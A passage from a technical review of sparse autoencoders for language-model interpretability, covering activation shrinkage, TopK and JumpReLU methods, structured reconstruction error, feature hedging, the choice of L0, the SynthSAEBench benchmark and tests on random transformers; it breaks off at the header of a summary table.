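TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty. They keep only the k largest activations and minimize reconstruction error alone. In the one-latent example, this error is (2 − a)², which is lowest when a is 2.

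Gao and colleagues checked this in trained SAEs by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for the non-negative activations that gave the lowest squared error. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the new activations were larger on average, as expected if the originals had shrunk. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction.

At the same L0, the TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than the L1 SAEs, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. Improving the activations closed only part of the gap, which agrees with the Gated SAE result. It also made the TopK reconstructions noticeably better, so a TopK encoder still makes errors on individual activations even though it does not underestimate them on average.

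In July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which penalise L0 directly. A latent that fires adds λ to the loss, whatever its activation. For a single latent, firing is worthwhile if x² is greater than λ, and the best activation is then exactly x. With a λ of 1, the two penalties give these results:

| True strength | Best activation with L1 penalty | Best activation with L0 penalty |
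|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10 |

The L0 penalty sets weak activations to zero and leaves strong ones unchanged. L0 has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the average loss over many inputs, which changes smoothly as a latent's threshold rises. They estimated the slope of this average from inputs on which the latent's pre-activation was very close to the threshold. Training raises the threshold if setting the latent to zero on those inputs would add less than λ to the squared error.

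On three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents consistently preserved more of the language model's performance than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and did as well as TopK SAEs or slightly better. Human raters found the latents of all three types about equally interpretable. JumpReLU SAEs also take less compute to train, because they need no second reconstruction and no sorting of activations.

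### Sparsity methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies commonly use methods that do not charge for the size of activations:

- *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses TopK, on the grounds that it is easier to train and reconstructs better than a ReLU SAE.
- *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty.
- *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across a batch, and activations above it pass through unchanged.
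- *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK specifically to reduce shrinkage.

The L1 penalty is still in use; Delisle and Tan, for example, added it to TopK SAEs. Adding it brings back the pressure toward smaller activations, so researchers who use it for stability may need to correct the activations afterwards.

There is no reason to expect this kind of shrinkage without an L1 penalty, and the 2024 measurements of Gated and TopK SAEs showed almost none. Individual activations can still be too small because of what Wright and Sharkey call regression dilution. If a latent's reading is the true strength plus noise from other features, the estimate with the lowest squared error usually lies between the reading and the feature's average strength. Strong activations therefore tend to be underestimated and weak ones overestimated. These errors can cancel out, so an SAE may have a γ of 1 and still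 underestimate a feature when it is strongest.

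## Large and structured reconstruction errors

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs largely avoid shrinkage, but their reconstructions still miss a substantial part of a language model's activations. This error falls only slowly as dictionaries grow, and much of what remains follows a regular pattern. There was little in the synthetic tests to suggest that the error would fall so slowly or be so regular.

### Why exact sums are easy to reconstruct

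Conjecture's researchers made each synthetic activation by adding up about five feature directions and nothing else. An SAE that has learned all the directions and detects which ones are active therefore leaves almost no reconstruction error.

A language model's activations may contain more than sparse features. Suppose the researchers had added random noise of equal strength in all 256 dimensions, and the noise made up a fifth of the variance. Five latents at their best strengths could match only about 5/256, or 2%, of the noise. An SAE with a perfect dictionary would then leave almost 20% of the variance unexplained, so a large error does not prove that an SAE has missed any features.

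The synthetic activations also had no later layers to process them, so the researchers could measure how far a reconstruction was from the original, but not whether the difference would have changed a model's predictions.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

The usual measure of accuracy is variance explained:

1 − E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − x̄‖²]

Here x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always outputs the average scores 0%, and one that reconstructs every activation exactly scores 100%.

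An SAE can easily score high on explained variance if activations vary mainly along a few directions. Delisle and Tan found layers in which a single direction held up to 99.9% of the variance, so an SAE could reach that score by reconstructing only that direction. An informal research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), describes a related problem in the middle layers of models of different sizes. At a fixed sparsity, the score could rise with model size because the activations varied more, even as the reconstructions preserved less of the models' behaviour.

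Loss recovered, the score in the earlier comparison of Gated and standard SAEs, measures the effect on predictions instead:

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Suppose the language model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.5 with the SAE's reconstructions and reaches 12 with the activations set to zero. Loss recovered is (12 − 3.5)/(12 − 3.0), or 94%, even though the rise from 3.0 to 3.5 cuts the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 5% to 3%. The score is high because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. If zeroing raised the loss only to 5, the same reconstructions would score 75%.

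Scores from different parts of a model are hard to compare because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, while zeroing an attention output removes one layer's contribution. This may partly explain why the standard SAEs for Gemma 7B scored so much higher in the residual stream than on attention outputs.

Bricken and colleagues used the loss as one test of a good decomposition. They claimed only that the latents explained "a non-trivial portion of the MLP layer" in their one-layer model.

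Gao and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on zeroing activations, so they asked how much compute it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss. When reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million latents replaced GPT-4's activations, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though loss recovered for the same SAE was 98.2%. The compute figure can also mislead. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute, and the 10% figure does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities.

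The newer SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues compared in 2025 and 2026 still left between 11% and 30% of the variance unexplained.

### A floor in the scaling law

If the error came only from features that a dictionary was too small to include, it should keep falling towards zero as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues tested how it falls by training TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4. For n latents, of which k are active, this formula fitted the share of variance left unexplained:

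exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term falls as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain n, so no increase in dictionary size lowers it. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Active latents | Dictionary size | First term | Second term | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 42% |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 30% |
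| 128 | 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 34% |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 23% |

With 32 of 16.8 million latents active, two thirds of the predicted error is in the term that increasing the total cannot reduce. The other term falls slowly, and halving it at this sparsity takes about 70 times as many latents.

Gao and colleagues were at first unsure whether to include a constant term in the formula, but including one made the fit much better. They suggested that activations might contain kinds of structure other than sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. Noise would look like a constant because adding more directions barely improves its reconstruction. In 4,000 dimensions, the best match among 16.8 million random directions would account for about 0.7% of a random noise vector's squared length, and doubling the number of directions would raise this only to 0.74%.

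The constant is an extrapolation and cannot hold for every possible dictionary, since a dictionary with a latent for every direction would leave no error. The formula also applies only when k is far below the number of dimensions. It is best read as a description of dictionaries that are trainable in practice.

### Errors compared with random changes

Errors of the same size can harm the language model by different amounts. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared the errors of SAEs for GPT-2 small with random errors of the same size. For each activation x, he picked a random point at the same distance from x as the reconstruction. He then ran the model with each of the two in place of x and measured the KL divergence from its normal predictions, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

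In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the factor was 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee tested two possible causes of the gap. Shrinkage was not responsible, because rescaling the original activation to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation at a single token, so it did not depend on errors at many tokens reinforcing one another. Some reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, while others did far more. The same tokens tended to have large gaps in several layers, but rare tokens did not have larger gaps on average than common ones.

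One reader thought the result might be a good sign. If later layers ignore small readings as interference, a random change has little effect because it alters each reading only slightly. An SAE that has found the right directions but misjudges a latent's strength puts its whole error on a direction that the model uses. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should then do consistently more harm than random changes, but he had seen the harm vary widely.

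He had also listed a simpler possibility, that the random points were a poor comparison. Suppose a model uses only 500 of its 1,000 dimensions. Half of a random change's squared length then lies in dimensions the model ignores. Since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change's length, the random change causes about half as much divergence as a change of the same length confined to the dimensions the model uses. This would explain a factor of 4.5 only if the model ignored about 78% of its dimensions.

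### A better-matched comparison

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) followed up this possibility. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had already tried to make the random changes more realistic by moving the original activation towards artificial ones with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations. But moving an activation x towards a random activation r means adding a multiple of r − x, which partly erases x and so is likely to do extra harm.

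Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated two artificial activations, r₁ and r₂, and moved x in the direction r₁ − r₂. This changes x mostly along directions in which real activations vary, without subtracting x itself.

With this comparison, random changes generally had about the same effect as the SAE's errors. In layer 6, the two effects were nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Changes based on the difference between two real activations gave similar results. The match was much less consistent across other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

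Most of Gurnee's gap therefore seems to arise because activations vary more in some directions than in others. This removes the evidence for an unusually harmful kind of error, but the reconstructions still change GPT-2's predictions just as much. Conjecture's random directions covered the space almost evenly, so its synthetic data could not have shown the difference between the two comparisons, even with a model attached.

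Lee and Heimersheim also studied end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the language model's output, either alone or together with reconstruction accuracy. These SAEs had large reconstruction errors but changed the model's predictions relatively little, so a lower squared error does not guarantee that an SAE preserves those predictions better.

### The part of the error that a linear map predicts

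In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of the error vector, x − x̂, they could predict by multiplying the activation x by one fixed matrix.

Testing whether a fixed matrix can predict an SAE's error from the activation helps distinguish missing latents from other mistakes. Suppose two features point along the axes and an SAE has a latent only for the first. It reconstructs (2, 1) as (2, 0) and (3, 4) as (3, 0), so its error is always the second entry of the activation. A fixed matrix can predict this error perfectly by copying that entry. If the SAE's mistakes instead depend on which latents fire, no fixed matrix can reproduce them all.

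Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The matrices predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and less for larger dictionaries and higher L0. Shrinkage could not account for this, because an error due to shrinkage alone would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the activation, and the predicted errors had a similarity of only about 0.5.

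They called the predictable part of the error linear and the rest nonlinear. As dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the linear part shrank. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as a share of the activations' variance, even though the dictionaries differed in size by orders of magnitude. In other layers it fell somewhat, but there were too few SAEs to be sure of the trend.

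Engels and colleagues split the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 16,000 latents into linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, then trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. Latents from the linear part were also about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences favor the linear part, but they are small.

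A further test checked how well a linear probe could predict the squared length of the error. A probe should do this well if the error is a sum of nearly orthogonal features with typical strengths. For example, a feature that has strength 2 when present adds 4 to the squared length, and one that has strength 3 adds 9. A probe that gives them weights of 2 and 3 produces those numbers. Probes predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length of the whole error, but did notably worse on its nonlinear part. The nonlinear part therefore looks less like a sum of features that the SAE has yet to learn.

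To interpret these results, Engels and colleagues divided the error into three sources:

- **Absent features**, which have no latent.
- **Dense content**, which is not a sparse sum of features at all.
- **Introduced error**, which the SAE adds by misjudging the directions or strengths of features it has learned.

They tested their method on artificial activations in which they could control each source of error. For these activations they used an SAE's own reconstructions, which are exact sums of known directions. They removed latents to imitate absent features, added noise to the activations to imitate dense content, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of dense content had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the nonlinear part had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output. On this evidence, the linear part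 consists mainly of absent features and dense content, and the nonlinear part mainly of introduced error.

The same check failed on data closer to Conjecture's, with 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and about 100 active at once. Even without noise, the method's estimate of introduced error changed with the number of absent features, when it should have stayed constant. Synthetic data can therefore make a method look worse than it is, as well as better, probably because real dictionaries have structure that random directions lack. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that artificial activations resembled real ones more closely when they copied the statistics and geometry of SAE latents. Even these activations lacked the plateaus around real ones, where small changes hardly affect the model's output.

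### Missing features, dense signals and noise

Undiscovered rare features clearly account for some of the error but are unlikely to account for all of it. The error falls as dictionaries grow, and Leask and colleagues found latents in larger dictionaries that supplied missing information. But if undiscovered features were the only cause, a larger dictionary should fix the error on tokens whose features it had gained and leave the error on other tokens unchanged. Engels and colleagues found instead that large SAEs mostly struggled with the same tokens as small ones, and that multiplying a small SAE's squared error by a constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error quite well.

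Dense signals could produce an error that a larger dictionary does little to reduce, because the constraint may be the number of active latents. Gurnee notes that GPT-2 encodes a token's position in about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing position alone accurately may take about 20 active latents. That would be a third of the active latents in an SAE with an L0 of 60, and an SAE with a lower L0 might leave out some of the position information. This agrees with the formula of Gao and colleagues, in which the term that does not depend on dictionary size falls as k, the number of active latents, rises. Features that form curves could have a similar effect, since each may need several latents at once.

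The results of Engels and colleagues are also consistent with dense signals. When they extrapolated the trends in Gemma 2 9B to larger dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear part of the error, which implies that some linear error would remain at any dictionary size. They suggest adding a small channel to SAEs for dense signals, with no sparsity limit.

Noise would also produce a floor, but leaving out noise that the model ignores should be harmless. Engels and colleagues tested this by adding each part of the error back to the reconstruction. Both parts improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, the linear part perhaps slightly more. Noise already in the activations should appear mainly in the linear part, so the improvement from adding that part back is evidence that it contains information the model uses. The result is weaker evidence about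 the nonlinear part, because undoing the SAE's own mistakes would also improve the predictions. The test covered one layer of one model.

### The limits of a one-layer encoder

Some of the error could come from the encoder. An SAE's encoder applies the same weights and one ReLU to every input, whereas older sparse coding methods search for the best latent activations for each input separately. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's activations are than the best ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) still lists this gap as a limitation of standard SAEs.

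In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that a one-layer encoder must have an amortisation gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together, even if an ideal method could recover every feature.

The three directions in a plane from the introduction, which add up to zero, illustrate the problem. The latent for t₁ has activation ReLU(w · x + b), which should be 2 whenever the first feature has strength 2, whether that feature occurs alone, with the second or with the third. For the other features to make no difference, w · t₂ and w · t₃ must both be 0. Then w · t₁ must also be 0, because the directions add up to zero, so the latent has the same activation on every input and detects nothing. A search for the sparsest combination of directions would succeed, because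 each point has only one.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and exactly 3 active at a time. They scored each method by how well its latent activations correlated with the true strengths, which the MMCS does not measure. When the methods had to learn both the directions and the strengths, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the SAE. Part of this advantage may arise because the true strengths could be negative, which the SAE's ReLU latents cannot represent. But when both encoders used the true directions, one with an extra hidden layer also scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary one, even though its activations could not be negative either.

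Features were much easier to recover from Conjecture's data. In compressed sensing theory, the number of dimensions needed to recover K active features out of N grows in proportion to K ln(N/K). The data in this experiment had 1.6 times K ln(N/K) dimensions, while Conjecture's had about 11 times, which left so little interference that a one-layer encoder can come close to the right answer.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested stronger methods on GPT-2, with 16,896 latents each:

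| Method | Variance unexplained | L0 | Median interpretability (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 6.1% | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 5.5% | 31 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 7.0% | about 19 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer reduced the error by a tenth while using fewer latents, and its latents were easier to interpret. This partly eases Bricken and colleagues' worry about strong methods, but an interpretable latent may still not correspond to anything the model uses. Sparse coding had the largest error but also the fewest active latents, and O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for data on this scale.

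Engels and colleagues tried a stronger method on Gemma 2 9B, keeping the trained dictionaries and searching for better latent activations for each input with the same number of active latents. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The search was not guaranteed to find the best activations, and the dictionaries had been trained with a weak encoder, so training with a stronger one might reduce the error more. Still, the reductions in both models are small compared with the error that remains. O'Neill and colleagues proved that the amortisation gap exists, which makes it the best-established cause of reconstruction error, but it appears to be one of the smaller causes.

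## Which assumptions were responsible

The early synthetic data differed from a language model's activations in many ways, so comparing the two cannot show which differences mattered. A better test is to change one property of the synthetic data and train the same kind of SAE again. Chanin et al. did this for absorption and found that making one feature imply another was enough to produce it. Later experiments changed other conditions, including the correlations between features, the size of the dictionary and the number of latents that could fire.

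### Correlated features in a small dictionary

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, tested the effect of correlation using two features at right angles, each with a strength of 1 when present. An SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly, whether their correlation was positive or negative and even with a weak L1 penalty. Moderate correlation therefore did not prevent recovery when the SAE had enough latents for every feature.

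The researchers then trained SAEs with a single latent. Ideally, it would represent the first feature, f₁, and ignore the second, f₂. Whether it did so depended on how the features occurred together:

| Relation between the features | Frequency of f₂ when f₁ is present | Frequency of f₂ when f₁ is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | f₁ |
| f₂ implies f₁ | 20% | 0% | f₁ plus some of f₂ |
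| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some of f₂, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some of f₂ |

A latent in a sparse dictionary can mix two features, which is called feature hedging. This happens because a latent that represents two features imperfectly can have a lower reconstruction error than one that represents a single feature exactly.

The case where f₂ implies f₁ is simple enough to solve. Suppose f₁ occurs alone in a share p of samples and together with f₂ in a share q. The latent uses one direction for both encoder and decoder, at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, and its activation is the dot product of that direction with the input. The squared error is then the squared length of the input minus the square of the activation:

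f₁ alone: 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

both: 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ

The average error is p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ), which is lowest when

tan 2θ = 2q/p

The best angle is zero only if the features never occur together. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, it is 17°, and tilting the latent this far lowers the average error from 0.10 to 0.07. For the frequencies in the table, p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, so the best angle is 13° and the latent contains 0.24 times as much of f₂ as of f₁, which is close to the ratio of about a quarter in the trained SAE's latent.

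A rougher calculation explains the sign of the mixing in the other cases. Suppose the latent fires exactly when f₁ is present, and ignore the L1 penalty. The SAE's bias does best to store the average activation of the samples without f₁, and the latent should add the difference between that average and the average of the samples with f₁. This difference is

f₁ + (frequency of f₂ with f₁ − frequency of f₂ without f₁) × f₂

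The second term has the same sign as the correlation between the features, and it is zero when they are independent. In that case, the bias should also contain f₂ at a strength of 0.2, as Chanin and colleagues found.

A high L1 penalty prevented the mixing of positively correlated features because a latent for one feature that contains some of the other also fires when the other occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. It did not help when features were negatively correlated or when one implied the other, because mixing causes no extra firing in those cases.

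Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty, needs a latent for each feature and becomes more common in larger dictionaries. Hedging reduces the reconstruction error when a feature has no latent, so making a dictionary smaller to avoid absorption causes more hedging.

Hedging could also help explain why researchers could not find a true number of features. If a small dictionary contains latents that blend features, its latents are not a subset of those in a larger dictionary. Their directions should change whenever a missing feature gets its own latent.

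To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. They measured how far the original decoder directions had moved within the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the movement within the space spanned by 64 random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference was much higher for small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero with 65,536. Part of this difference may arise even without hedging, because trained latents tend to lie where activations vary most, and changes in the original latents may lie there too.

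A single example fits the theory more directly. When the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, the new latent fired on references to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets but also to link other files.

Matryoshka SAEs are also more prone to hedging, because their smallest dictionaries must reconstruct activations with very few latents. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. With one parent and three equally common children, the two effects almost cancelled out at a weight of 0.25. When the children differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them. In Gemma 2 2B, giving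 each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five orthogonal features, the first of which was correlated with the other four. Each feature was active in 40% of samples, so two were active on average.

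A BatchTopK SAE with an average L0 of 2 recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included a component of the first feature, positive or negative depending on the sign of their correlation with it. Uncorrelated features did not mix. The mixing occurred even though training started from the correct dictionary, so the training objective itself favoured it.

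The next experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 found all 50. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many correct latents, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At that L0, the trained SAE still reconstructed the data better than an SAE that contained the true features, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88.

The researchers' proof uses two latents, only one of which can fire on each input. If the second latent already matches f₂, the first has to reconstruct both f₁ alone and the two features together, so its average error is the same as in the hedging calculation, p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ). With p and q both at 0.4, tilting the latent by 32° minimizes the error, lowering it from 0.40 to 0.15. The proof requires only that the features sometimes occur together, not that they are correlated. However, its limit of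 one active latent per input is stricter than the L0 of 1.8 at which uncorrelated features stayed separate.

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type with the lowest error. If L0 is too low, this method would lead them to reject a perfect dictionary. The comparisons of Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs relied partly on such plots, so a lower error at the same L0 is weaker evidence of better latents than it seemed.

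In early tests on synthetic data, Conjecture's SAEs failed when a high L1 coefficient left too few latents active. This gave some warning that L0 could be too low, but researchers who worked on language models mostly did not apply the result. They usually treated L0 as a matter of preference, trading sparser latents against better reconstructions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right L0 without knowing the features. They calculated the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, because mixed latents overlap more. On synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also most useful for classifying texts at around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers concluded that most SAEs in use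 are too sparse.

The method is better at ruling out low L0 values than at identifying the correct one. For Gemma, the curve had a long, shallow minimum, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to improve while others got worse. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. When the researchers gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, it worked best at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common, instead of 11. Even at that L0, hedging kept its latents from being perfect. We therefore can't infer from an estimate of the right L0 how many features a language model has active at once.

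The starting L0 also mattered. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually came down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and came up to 11 did not fully recover. This is another reason to raise a sparsity penalty gradually, as Anthropic did to prevent dead latents.

### SynthSAEBench

These tests used at most 50 features. SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described in the introduction, combines several of the missing properties on a larger scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation as follows:

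1. It draws a random number for each feature from a normal distribution with weak correlations. The feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how common the feature is. The frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% and follow a power law.
2. It switches off any feature whose parent is inactive. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees with 10,880 features in total, and at most one child of each parent can be active.
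3. It gives each active feature a strength, which averages between 4 and 5 depending on the feature. Children are stronger when their parent is stronger.
4. It adds up the active features' directions, multiplied by their strengths, and a constant bias.

On average, 34 features are active. The first step correlates the features' presence directly, whereas Conjecture's recipe correlated only their probabilities. But the correlations are small, typically about 0.05 between two of the underlying random numbers, and most of the dependence between features comes from the trees.

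The features interfere somewhat more than Conjecture's did, mainly because more of them are active. When measuring one active feature with a dot product, the others typically shift the reading by about 21% of that feature's strength, compared with 14% in Conjecture's data. The feature directions are slightly further apart than Conjecture's, with a similarity of about 0.15 between closest neighbours instead of 0.19.

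Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained standard L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder.

Several results resembled those from language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions and were best at detecting features, but their reconstructions were poor.
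- Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions, but were poor at detecting features.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed about equally well.
- As L0 rose, latents missed fewer cases of their features but fired more often when those features were absent.
- Even the best SAE detected features less well than simple classifiers trained on the correct answers.

The researchers also varied one property at a time. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction for most types of dictionary but made detection slightly worse, as expected from hedging. When each feature's strength varied more, the latents' directions improved, but detection got worse because weak features are hard to distinguish from interference.

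Reducing the number of dimensions, which increases interference, worsened the reconstructions of the other SAEs but unexpectedly improved those of Matching Pursuit, even as its directions and its detection of features got worse. Matching Pursuit was using the overlaps between directions to fit the activations without finding the features. This result partly supports Bricken and colleagues' early preference for a weak encoder, though O'Neill and colleagues got more interpretable latents from an encoder with an extra layer.

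Dead latents also appeared in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15, and in greater numbers in Matryoshka SAEs, despite an auxiliary loss designed to revive them. There were four features for every latent, so a shortage of features to represent cannot explain the dead latents. Many of them still fired very occasionally, much like the latents in Bricken and colleagues' ultralow density cluster. Standard SAEs avoided this problem when the L1 penalty started low and rose gradually. This is strong evidence against using the number of dead latents as a measure of spare capacity.

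SynthSAEBench provides less evidence about the other surprises. Its scores cover reconstruction, directions, detection, L0 and dead latents, so they do not separate absorption from other missed cases or measure shrinkage. Its most common features are active often enough that a correct dictionary should contain some dense latents, but the scores do not show whether such latents represent single features. The main experiments also use only one dictionary size, so they cannot show how latents split as a dictionary grows.

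Finding the same ranking of SAE types on toy data and on language models does not prove that the toy data are realistic, because quite different data could produce the same ranking.

Other researchers have begun to use the data to test the scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench with four controls. Three are deliberately damaged SAEs, with random weights or with their decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The fourth is a perfect dictionary of the 4,096 most common features, with the correct activations. A reliable score should rank the perfect dictionary first and the damaged SAEs last. This check is impossible on a language model because nobody has a perfect dictionary for one.

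### Training that gets stuck

Hedging and absorption can be the best solutions to the training objective. Other failures occur because training stops at a worse solution, known as a spurious minimum. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents of which only one can fire at a time:

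- The first latent has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½). It fires with an activation of 1 on either feature.
- The second latent has all its weights at zero and never fires.

The SAE reconstructs both features as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½ each. Changing only the first latent's encoder or only its decoder increases the error. Changing both cannot reduce it either, because one direction cannot reconstruct two perpendicular features with a total error below 1. The second latent could reduce the error to zero, but it receives no gradient while it is inactive. The SAE therefore has one dead latent and one that responds to two unrelated features.

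Tang and colleagues prove that such minima are common. If an encoder can make one latent respond to several features while each feature activates exactly one latent, training can stop at a corresponding solution with positive error. They also trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and found that resampling the dead latents lowered its final loss. This fits their explanation, but any method that put dead latents to use might also have lowered the loss.

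Tang and colleagues' explanation of absorption is weaker. They show only that if one latent can respond to every breed of dog, an encoder can also give one breed its own latent and have the general latent respond to the rest. They do not explain why training moves towards absorption, because their main analysis has no sparsity penalty. The proof by Chanin et al. does explain this.

The group's own synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions with about ten active at a time, many more than the theory allows for. With 16,000 latents, TopK SAEs found 85% of these features, where a match required a cosine similarity above 0.95. Standard SAEs found none, and their average best similarity was 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for random directions.

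Conjecture's SAEs recovered features from a large dictionary, with up to eight latents per feature, so the last result does not show that standard SAEs cannot do this. The results probably differ because the SAEs were tuned differently and the benchmark had more active features. Tang and colleagues also compared encoder directions with the true features, while Conjecture used decoder directions. Synthetic tests can therefore give different results even when both use sparse sums of linear features.

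### Scores on random transformers

A synthetic test should also include data without the structure that researchers hope to find. A reader of Conjecture's post had proposed training an SAE on random points in a square, and transformers with random weights are a similar check for language models. The study mentioned in the introduction, since retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

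They compared each trained model with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers, and with a control that received new random noise in place of each token. Another language model described a sample of 100 latents per SAE, as in Cunningham and colleagues' method. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the latent.

Interpretability scores for the trained and random versions were often similar, especially in the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores followed the same pattern. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

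Latents in the random versions tended to fire on one token or a few, while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked more abstract properties. Latents do not get higher scores on the usual metrics for this wider range, since a description such as "fires on the word 'cat'" is easy to verify.

The introduction's explanation is that random networks preserve some of the structure of their input text. Heap and colleagues also consider that these networks may add to that structure.

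The similar scores limit what the early successes on language models could prove. Researchers had accepted synthetic recovery and interpretable latents as two separate signs that SAEs worked. But synthetic recovery depended on data built to suit the method, and interpretable latents can appear even when the language model is untrained. Reproducibility is a more demanding test, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that few latents in a random GPT-2 reappeared across SAE training runs.

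### Causes of the seven surprises

The table covers these experiments and those from earlier sections, including tests with hierarchical features and with features that form curves. The second column lists properties of the data, scores and training that kept each surprise from appearing or being recognised in the early tests.

| Surprise | Condition behind it | Does changing the condition reproduce it? | Strength of the evidence |
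|---|---|---|---|
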